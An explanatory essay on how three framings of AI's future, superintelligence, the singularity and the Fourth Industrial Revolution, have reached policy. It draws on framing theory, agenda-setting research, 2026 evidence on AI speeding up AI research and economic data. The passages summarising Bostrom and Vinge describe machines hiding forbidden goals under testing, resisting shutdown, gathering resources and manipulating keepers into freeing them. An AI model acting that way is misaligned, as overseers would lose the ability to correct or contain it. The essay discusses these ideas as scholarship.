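# How superintelligence, the singularity and the Fourth Industrial Revolution have framed AI policy

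## Three names for AI's future, and how a name can reach policy

In October 2017 President Moon Jae-in of South Korea launched a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, according to Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017). Moon later recalled in his government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) that the committee had picked data, networks and artificial intelligence (AI) as new industries for the state to support. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the vocabulary of the US executive branch.

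The two presidents were describing overlapping technologies, but the names they used imply different work for a government. A country can prepare for an industrial revolution much as it once prepared for railways or electricity, whereas a superintelligence, in the word's usual sense, might outthink the people preparing for it. These names and a third, the technological singularity, have been used to explain to the public and officials what kind of thing AI is. Scholars of communication, science and politics have each worked out part of how such a phrase gets from a book or a speech into policy. In every case it is hard to tell how much the name itself mattered, since a government might have founded the same committee or funded the same laboratories under another name.

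### The three names

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with a 2014 book, but the idea dates from the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve their own design and each generation makes the next one faster or better. AI companies now use several definitions, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, though most people who use the word still mean something hypothetical. The American order instead gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so the capitalised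 term covers ordinary software.

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict the future beyond it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its familiar form in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace present-day warnings about AI, including Bostrom's, back through Kurzweil and Vinge to Good. This shared ancestry helps explain why people conflate the singularity with superintelligence. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, describes talk of the singularity as talk of a near future in which artificial superintelligence surpasses human thought. But superintelligence refers only to a mind's ability, and it would not bring a singularity if engineers reached it by small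 steps over many decades and institutions kept up.

The Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) is the claim that digital, physical and biological technologies are merging to form a new industrial era, after those of steam, electricity and computing. The phrase predates 2016, but Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised it that year at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January and in a short book. Korea Exposé's *What's With South Korea's Fuss About the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* describes presidential candidates, lawmakers and even private cram schools using the phrase in South Korea. AI appears here as one of several technologies, alongside robots, drones and self-driving cars. Korea Information Society notes that the writer Jeremy Rifkin disputes the number in the name, holding that the world is still early in its third industrial revolution.

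### Frames and imaginaries

To frame a subject is to pick out some of its features and make them easier to notice and remember. *Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, gives the standard account of what frames do. They have four functions: to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters who used it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and presented US support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not perform all four functions. For example, a speaker who says the singularity will soon make the future unpredictable describes a very large problem but gives officials little idea of what to do about it.

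Wording alone can change which option people choose. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Presented that way, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

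That is a large effect, but large effects are more likely when a problem is unfamiliar and people are given one wording, with nobody arguing for another. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced readers, because people bring their own convictions. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster asks about it purely as a matter of public health.

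A frame's omissions may matter more for policy than its emphasis. According to Entman, American leaders before the 1991 Gulf War debated whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time first. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news. As a result, few people came to support it, and the leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Debates about AI can narrow in the same way. Officials discussing how to prepare their industries for the 4IR have no obvious occasion to ask whether anyone should build a machine more intelligent than humans, and speakers on a superintelligence panel may never mention warehouse workers' wages.

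A frame gains the most influence when it becomes the ordinary term for its subject. Entman takes this point from the sociologist William Gamson, who used "affirmative action" as his example. Once nearly everyone uses a term, a speaker who uses another risks sounding ignorant or being ignored. The American renaming is an attempt to make a new term standard by decree, but Giella found some federal agencies still writing "AI" more than two months later.

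A frame can exist in a single speech. The science-studies scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 for something more durable. Jasanoff gave a fuller definition in 2015, which Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne quote in full in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept. She defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds that people who hold such a vision share an understanding of social life and order, which they believe can be achieved through advances in science and technology and can support those advances.

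The original example was nuclear power. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) describe how the US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control and so needed "containment". In South Korea the governing idea was "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although they had the same physics and the same news.

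Jasanoff first wrote about nations and later extended the concept to companies, professional societies and social movements. It therefore suits the World Economic Forum or an AI laboratory, but applying it raises two difficulties. The first is that the definition refers to desirable futures. The 4IR and Kurzweil's singularity easily meet that condition. A warning that superintelligence may kill everyone meets it only if one counts the safe future that the warning is meant to protect, so Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the term when they apply it to stories about risk. The second is that if a vision needs institutional support to count as an imaginary, nobody can say the imaginary caused those institutions without separate evidence of which came first. Hendriks and colleagues describe shared visions shaping technology, and technology then shaping what a society can imagine.

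### How an issue reaches the agenda

A policy agenda is the limited set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time, and most problems never get onto it. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known explanation of which ones do. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present his explanation as a theory for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way, and that description suits AI well.

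Kingdon pictured three streams that flow through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions, but not others, as problems they ought to fix, often because of an accident or a crisis. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts and civil servants refine for years, sometimes without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three come together briefly in what Kingdon called a policy window. A "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to put time, money and reputation into the effort, then has to connect them by showing that a favoured proposal answers the current problem.

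Entman's account and Kingdon's overlap here. A speaker whose framing includes a remedy has already done part of the entrepreneur's job by attaching a proposal to the problem.

Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes a change of leadership as the plainest example of movement in the politics stream. South Korea changed leaders in 2017. The candidates were already using Schwab's phrase, and Moon remembered launching the committee right after taking office. An analyst should be a little suspicious of how neatly this fits Kingdon's scheme, since almost any success looks like a window in hindsight. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that researchers apply the framework without rigour and attach different meanings to its central terms. Failures are a useful corrective, because Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows open and most close before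 anyone uses them.

### Attention, institutions, money and rules

The claim that a phrase "shaped policy" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Attention is the easiest form of influence to measure. Researchers can count mentions of a phrase in speeches, news stories, bills and national strategies, or count legislative hearings on it. These counts need care because a mention may be a joke or a criticism, and a rise means little without a comparison to other phrases over the same period.

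Institutions are the committees, offices and research institutes that governments set up. An institution's legal mandate, staff, access to the head of government and survival are more telling than its title and founding date. South Korea's Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee reported directly to the president. In July 2022, under President Moon's successor, the science ministry announced that the government would abolish it, as Kim reported in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*.

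Evidence that a name has affected spending comes from budgets, which can show what a legislature appropriated, what agencies then spent, and whether the money was new. Checking that the money was new is especially important because ministries move existing programmes under fashionable headings. A large total for "4IR investment" may include broadband and robotics grants that predate the phrase.

Binding rules are statutes, regulations and orders in force. They can be measured by whom they oblige, what they require, and the penalty for refusal. The American order is binding because it requires federal employees to change their vocabulary. But it did not change the legal definitions, as Dickey emphasised in *AI by any other name?* the day after Trump signed it, and the change of name by itself places no duty on a company that builds AI.

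Attention often fails to lead to policy, partly because getting onto the agenda and getting adopted are separate contests. Signé reviews research that splits Kingdon's window in two. In an "agenda window" a problem is linked to a proposal, and in a later "decision window" politicians bargain over whether to adopt it, subject to vetoes and party numbers. In Øvald's (2024) even more sceptical version, the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, which different people with different skills must then turn into law. Someone who promotes a phrase may be very good at winning headlines but have no votes to offer in committee. Another crisis may also draw attention away in the meantime.

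Officials also respond selectively to public discussion of AI. Signé describes work by Schiff (2024), which found that social-media attention to AI generally led attention in the US Congress. When Schiff separated the topics, this held for the economic side of AI but not for the ethical side, even though members of Congress were talking about ethics more and more. If that pattern extends beyond Congress, advocates who describe AI in terms of jobs and growth start with an advantage. However, the result concerns only the attention of the public and policymakers, so it gives no reason to expect that a budget or a statute followed.

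Some of the four outcomes can also be attributed to a name more confidently than others. A hearing on "the Fourth Industrial Revolution" could hardly have had that title without Schwab. To judge whether the phrase increased a country's spending, one would have to compare that spending with what the country spent before the phrase came into use, or with a similar country that spent as much under another name.

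### Rivals in one speech

People who frame AI differently tend to recommend different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies. Those who present it as the next industrial revolution usually recommend investment, new skills and help for firms to adopt the technology, while those who present it as a coming superintelligence may want to slow or stop its development. A government could in principle fund faster adoption and also limit the most powerful systems, but these policies call for different ministries and experts, and they compete for ministers' limited time.

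People who use the same name for AI's future don't necessarily favour the same policy, though. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifesto-style texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen also expects AI to transform civilisation, but he sees regulators as the obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute declines to argue about far futures and asks for the power to refuse systems that harm marginalised communities. With only one text for each camp, the comparison can show what advocates recommend but not which of them governments heeded. It does show that people who agree that AI will change everything can recommend opposite policies. Similarly, Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" as praise, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI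 officer, used it in a warning against a "handover" of society to machines.

One person can use several framings together. Guy Zidkia, a technology executive whom Giella interviewed, defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds, then called the change a "revolution" that would replace human cognitive as well as physical strength. A minister could, without contradiction, announce a new industrial revolution, predict that it will end in superintelligence, and add that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards. A researcher counting mentions would record that speech under all three framings, even if the only AI measure in the minister's next budget was a retraining scheme.

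## What each framing claims and what it asks governments to do

Writers on superintelligence and the singularity expect machines to take over much of the work of improving machines. Schwab's case for a Fourth Industrial Revolution depends instead on how widely people use new technology, and it could hold even if no machine ever improved another.

### Machines that design machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the original argument for an intelligence explosion. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine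 would be the last invention people ever had to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition leads to Good's explosion only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of their work. Otherwise, machines that are better engineers than any human could keep designing better successors, but each would take longer than the last.

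Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, then sets out a theory of the brain that he hoped would help engineers build it. He thought they would probably succeed before the end of the twentieth century. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

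Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about Good's condition that the machine be docile. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable machine might have a pointless final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal would give the machine a reason to avoid being switched off, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, some of which people need to live. Testing might not reveal the problem, since a machine with a goal its makers would forbid would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to resist them. If one machine improved too quickly for any rival to catch up, it might gain enough power to decide the future by itself.

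The danger does not depend on machines being hostile to people. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, concludes that serious accounts of the danger concern indifferent machines and that robot uprisings are film fiction.

Bostrom concluded that developers must solve the control problem before they build a superintelligence, because they may get only one attempt. He recommended speeding up research on control relative to research on capability. He also wanted rival developers to collaborate, so that none of them would neglect safety to win a race. The urgency of this advice depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If they improved slowly, they could still have dangerous goals, but engineers would have more chances to notice a bad design and governments would have time to respond.

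### The limit of prediction

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument but drew a different lesson from it. At a symposium NASA co-sponsored, Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that is "awake", a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, people linked very closely to computers, and brains improved biologically. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

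Vinge argued that once a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much faster and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent minds. He wrote that the models people use to forecast the future, which are based on a world in which humans are the cleverest inventors, "must be discarded" at the singularity. Good had already written that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and that he could not guess what principles they would use.

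Vinge thought governments could do little to prevent the singularity. Even if all of them feared it, he wrote, progress would continue, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. He also doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, he argued, so competition would favour machines without them.

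The argument against bans assumes that some competitor can always carry on. That is plausible for work that needs only a clever programmer and a desktop computer, but less so for work that needs huge quantities of specialised chips from a few suppliers.

Vinge's one practical proposal was to take "intelligence amplification" as seriously as AI. He suggested research on better interfaces and on software that users can guide as well as consult, along with chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He had hoped this would be a safer path but admitted that he had not found one, partly because amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite.

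In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil is much more confident about dates. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns": people use each generation of technology to build the next, so measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially, and the growth rate itself rises. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. By extending these trends, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

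Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and overcome disease and ageing. Eden distinguishes this scenario from one in which AI surpasses unenhanced humans, and attributes much of the confusion in the debate to calling both "the singularity". The two scenarios call for different policies. Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields of research and wanted more spending on defences against particular dangers, such as engineered viruses.

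### A new industrial era

Schwab's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) gives three reasons for regarding current changes as a new revolution rather than a continuation of the computer age. The first is velocity: change is exponential, whereas in earlier revolutions it was linear. The second is breadth and depth, since many technologies are combining and changing how people live as well as what they make. The third is systems impact, meaning that whole industries, countries and societies are changing together.

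Schwab worried most about inequality. He compared Detroit's three largest companies in 1990, which employed 1.2 million people, with Silicon Valley's three largest in 2014, which earned about the same revenue with 137,000 employees. He argued that the owners of capital and a few highly skilled workers would gain while people in the middle of the labour market lost ground. He asked governments to reform education, to make regulation more "agile" as technologies changed, and to work closely with companies and civil society.

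Schwab named no threshold that would show the Fourth Industrial Revolution had failed to occur, and almost any year brings new technology that somebody could count towards a new industrial era. Vinge's forecast, by contrast, will be wrong if 2030 passes without a superhuman intelligence.

### The sign of one exponent

A simple equation separates these futures. Let I stand for the capability of the best machines, and suppose it grows at the rate

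dI/dt = c·I^(1+ε)

Here c sets the initial speed, and ε (epsilon) determines how the growth rate changes as capability rises. If ε is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If ε is positive, more capable machines raise that percentage. If ε is negative, the percentage falls, because further improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = (1 − εct)^(−1/ε) when ε is not zero, and exponential growth, I = e^(ct), when it is. With c at 0.1 a year, capability grows as follows.

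| Years from start | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

The infinity is a sign that the equation no longer describes anything real. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow growth first. But the table shows why sensible people can disagree. After five years the three paths are so close that the error in any realistic measure of capability would hide the gap, but fifteen years later one path has reached infinity.

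The dramatic form of Good's explosion requires a positive ε. Vinge also described the negative case, writing that if engineers failed to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, hardware progress would level off and no runaway would follow. Bostrom expressed the same dispute as the effort and skill applied to improving a machine divided by the machine's resistance to improvement. Kurzweil's accelerating exponential lies between the second and third columns because his growth rate rises but capability stays finite at every date.

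A superintelligence could arrive under any of the three values of ε. If it required a hundredfold increase in capability, it would take 18 years with ε at 0.5, 46 years with ε at zero and 180 years with ε at −0.5. Governments would face the same problem of control in each case, but they would have a few electoral terms to prepare in the first and several generations in the last.

The 4IR claim does not depend on the value of ε, although Schwab did remark that new technology begets newer technology. His main conclusions would hold even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Companies would still take years to reorganise around the systems they can already buy, and workers would gain or lose from the change.

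### Five questions for a government

Officials who accept one of these arguments must still decide when to act, whom to regulate or help, and which department should take charge. None of the five writers assigned the problem to a particular department, so the last row of the table below is an inference from the remedies they proposed.

| | Superintelligence | Singularity | Fourth Industrial Revolution |
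|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Uncertain, but preparation must come first | By 2030 for Vinge, 2045 for Kurzweil | Already under way, over decades |
| Who acts | A few developers and the states able to restrain them | Competing inventors, with nobody in charge | Companies, schools, workers and governments |
| Who is harmed | Potentially everyone, including future generations | Potentially everyone for Vinge; Kurzweil expects most people to gain | Workers whose skills lose value, and places left behind |
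| Remedy | Control research, cooperation and limits on a race | Amplify human ability and build defences | Training, investment and flexible regulation |
| Likely owner | Security or science ministry, or the head of government's office | No obvious one; perhaps a research funder | Industry, labour and education ministries |

The singularity is the hardest of the three framings to turn into a ministry's work programme. If Vinge is right, laws can't prevent it and nobody can forecast what follows. The Fourth Industrial Revolution is easy to turn into a programme, because nearly every department already runs a scheme that could come under it.

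AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and officials could interpret that fact in any of these ways. An official worried about superintelligence would see AI doing part of the work of improving AI, and would ask how much sooner new models arrive as a result and whether engineers still check the code well enough to find a hidden flaw. That official might propose outside inspections of laboratories or limits on using a new model to build its successor.

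An official who expected a singularity would see the code as a sign that it was approaching, because Vinge predicted that automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs as it neared. This view leads to general advice, such as trusting twenty-year plans less, which is hard to write into a bill.

A labour ministry preparing for the Fourth Industrial Revolution would treat programming as an occupation and count how many junior programmers employers still hire. The education ministry would revise its computing courses. Both could do this work well without knowing whether the next AI model will take three months or twelve to build.

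The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it seems. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI eliminates that time. If their other tasks take as long as before, research becomes only about 1.7 times as fast. For a larger gain, AI must also help researchers choose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

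*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and gave each participant up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, which stayed the same throughout, wrote the code. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

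The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, which roughly means it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

In the same experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how quickly participants reached them. By that measure, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no such change. Models have become much quicker at reaching results a good researcher can reach, while the quality of their best work has improved more steadily.

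The models also invented nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 final submissions classified by originality, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. But neither did the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may have been too short for inventions. The tasks were also easier to score than most research. In versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop might be due to chance.

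*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The test is narrow because it has only one target method, but it measures the ability that matters most if future progress depends on new ideas.

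Evidence from inside a company gives more support to a positive ε. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

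The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

What a doubled pace means also depends on the units. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the pace using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. If each point stands for a fixed percentage gain in capability, a doubled pace means growth has become faster than exponential, as a positive ε predicts. If each point stands for a fixed amount of capability, ordinary exponential growth would eventually double the pace too.

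Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that time. But one doubling at one company is little data from which to estimate an exponent. The 2026 evidence makes it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research, though it is still uncertain how long this effect will outpace the growing difficulty of the work.

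Anthropic's safety policy already uses this feedback as a criterion. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is plausibly the reason. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

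### Floridi's objection

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022) dismisses the whole discussion as a distraction and accuses believers in the singularity of confusing two kinds of possibility. An earthquake could happen in Japan, and past earthquakes give people good reason to prepare for one. He argues that an ultraintelligent machine "could" appear only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, which is also true of an invisible teapot orbiting the sun.

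Floridi also distrusts extrapolation. He repeats a joke from *The Economist* that turkeys, whose average weight had more than doubled since 1929, would outgrow the planet within 6,000 years if the trend continued. Growth that looks exponential often follows an S-curve and levels off. He also writes that some 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, and that it is immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios instead of addressing such problems.

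One reply to Floridi starts from his own view that machines perform more and more tasks better than people without being intelligent at all. Good's argument concerns performance, so a machine with no understanding or inner life could still begin the process Good described if it outperformed every engineer at designing machines. Floridi would have to show that such systems cannot master machine design, and evidence from AI research has made that harder to maintain.

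Some of Floridi's factual premises are also out of date. In 2022 he could point out that no program had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that judges picked one model as the human 73 percent of the time. This suggests that Floridi's sense of the "foreseeable future" was too short, though it hardly proves that superintelligence is near, since he himself calls the test a very low bar.

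The point about S-curves is sounder. In the equation's terms, ε may be positive for a while and then turn negative. Kurzweil would answer that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, though nothing guarantees that one will. But a curve need not flatten at human ability, so a government might have to deal with machines far above that level even if progress then stopped.

Floridi's complaint about distraction can be fair even if superintelligence is possible, because officials have limited time. The problems he considers neglected include AI's effect on the environment, its threat to personal autonomy, and the need to share the gains and losses when millions of jobs change. A government thinking about an industrial revolution would already recognise most of these.

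### Output, productivity and jobs

The evidence for an industrial transformation is thinner than the publicity for AI might suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3 percent, with much of the spending going on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom, the figure was about 0.6 percent. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

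A country can have a construction boom because investors expect a Fourth Industrial Revolution, whether or not it comes. A better sign of one would be workers throughout the economy producing more per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a respectable gain but at the low end of the range for the past two years.

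Jobs data do not yet show mass displacement either. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. Goldman's count may miss people whom companies never hired because of AI, or include cuts that had other causes but that managers preferred to blame on technology.

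AI models that score well on tests can still have gaps in their ability to do office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly perform, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65 percent by the standards Epoch applies to its own employees. Such a model could save an employee much time, but an employer who dismissed that employee would still need someone to find and finish what the model missed.

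Schwab's supporters can reasonably cite the history of electricity in his defence. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David showed that American factories gained little productivity from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production around electric motors. AI may require a similar reorganisation. But this defence can excuse almost any disappointing figure, at least until someone says how long the delay should last.

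The distribution of income fits Schwab's argument better than productivity does. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. Schwab saw the same pattern in Detroit and Silicon Valley, but the share had been gradually falling for decades before he published his book, so AI can be at most a recent contributor.

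## How the Fourth Industrial Revolution spread from a trade fair to Davos

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" had been applied to different technologies for decades before Schwab used it. After the World Economic Forum made it the theme of its Davos meeting in January 2016, the magazine Slate traced the phrase to 1940, when Albert Carr used it for modern communications in a document titled "America's Last Chance". Carr warned Americans that their democracy was in danger and suggested a technological revolution as the way forward. In 1948 another writer applied the phrase to atomic energy and supersonic flight. It referred to electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and the information revolution in 1984.

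Slate judged that none of these earlier revolutions had gained any economic, social or political capital. A handful of quotations is weak evidence of how many people used the phrase, but it counts against the idea that the wording alone explains the phrase's later success, since governments had several chances to take it up before 2016. Unlike Carr, Schwab had an organisation that brought heads of government and chief executives together every year.

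### Industrie 4.0

The modern use of the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" began with a German plan for factories. In April 2011, three men presented the plan at the industrial trade fair in Hannover under a label they had invented, "Industrie 4.0". Henning Kagermann, a physicist and former head of the software company SAP, led Germany's national academy of engineering. Wolfgang Wahlster was a professor of AI. Wolf-Dieter Lukas was a senior official at the federal research ministry, so the label had a place in government from the start.

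In this account, the new revolution would come from connecting machines, warehouses and products over networks. Each part in the factory would carry a small transponder that transmits its position and the work it still needs, and the machines would adjust themselves to match. A company could then make a single customised product at a reasonable cost, starting only after a customer ordered it.

In 2017 the German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer published a detailed study of where this vision came from. She analysed more than 220 texts from 2009 to 2015 using the "sociology of knowledge approach to discourse", a method for tracing how people in a public debate establish something as accepted knowledge. She examined the opinions each text stated openly, as well as the economic interests, social relations and claims to expertise involved in its picture of the future.

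Pfeiffer noticed that little of the technology was new. Factories had programmed robots for decades by guiding them through a movement. Carmakers already gave every car body a barcode and could build each car to a customer's order, and engineers used data from machines to maintain them remotely. Some ideas were futuristic, such as wide industrial use of 3D printing, but no invention of 2011 explains why people began talking about a revolution that year.

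Her explanation is the financial crisis. In 2009 and 2010, consultants and economists published a series of studies raising concerns about the industrial strength of rich countries. Deloitte reported that American companies' return on assets had been falling for four decades, and ranked Germany eighth in the world for manufacturing competitiveness. Another study ranked Germany's economy as the most complex of 129, but a later publication used the same data to estimate future potential and put Germany near the bottom, close to Yemen.

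In January 2011 in Davos, the World Economic Forum launched a task force, a project and a council on manufacturing, with participants from Volkswagen, Bosch, Daimler and Siemens. They agreed to promote a "data-driven narrative" in favour of using public policy to support economic development. The Hannover launch followed three months later. Siegfried Russwurm, the participant from Siemens, later became a spokesman for the platform that promoted Industrie 4.0 in Germany. The phrase spread from Hannover to Davos, but according to Pfeiffer the idea behind it had already spread from Davos to Hannover.

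This order of events does not prove that the Forum's meetings produced the German plan. Three months is a short time to devise one, and Pfeiffer's source for what the participants agreed is a report the Forum published in 2012. Pfeiffer thinks personal connections, the influence of consultants and an outlook shared by politicians and executives were enough to explain the campaign, and she does not claim that anybody directed all of it. The texts better support her broader conclusion that worry about growth after 2009 did more than any new technology to start the debate.

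Pfeiffer describes Industrie 4.0 as a future that its promoters told, traded and tamed. They traded on it with growth forecasts. One study predicted that Industrie 4.0 would add €78 billion to six German industries by 2025, then applied a multiplier to the rest of the economy to reach €267.5 billion. Other researchers compared such studies and found that the cost of the necessary investment would probably cancel out the gain.

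The Forum assured companies that they could plan for the future. Its example was "Copy EXACTLY!", a method Intel had developed in the 1980s for reproducing a production line in its factories around the world, down to the colour of the workers' gloves. A technique that old was an odd illustration of a new revolution, but it did reflect the promoters' wish for production that depended less on the skills of any one place.

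### The Davos version

Schwab's version was much broader than the German one. Philbeck and Davis (2019), who both worked at the Forum, explain in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* that Industry 4.0 concerns digital technology in manufacturing, whereas the 4IR also includes gene editing, brain implants, politics and social norms. Schwab's version was therefore relevant even to countries with few factories, which had little use for Industry 4.0, because it might change their schools and hospitals.

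The meeting spread the phrase efficiently. In *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), the South African education researcher Ian Moll remarks that the Forum gathered world leaders in lavish surroundings, gave them a free book and sent them home with a formula to repeat. He also cites the researcher Alison Gillwald, who thinks the Forum's policy blueprints filled a vacuum in countries that had not publicly worked out what future they wanted.

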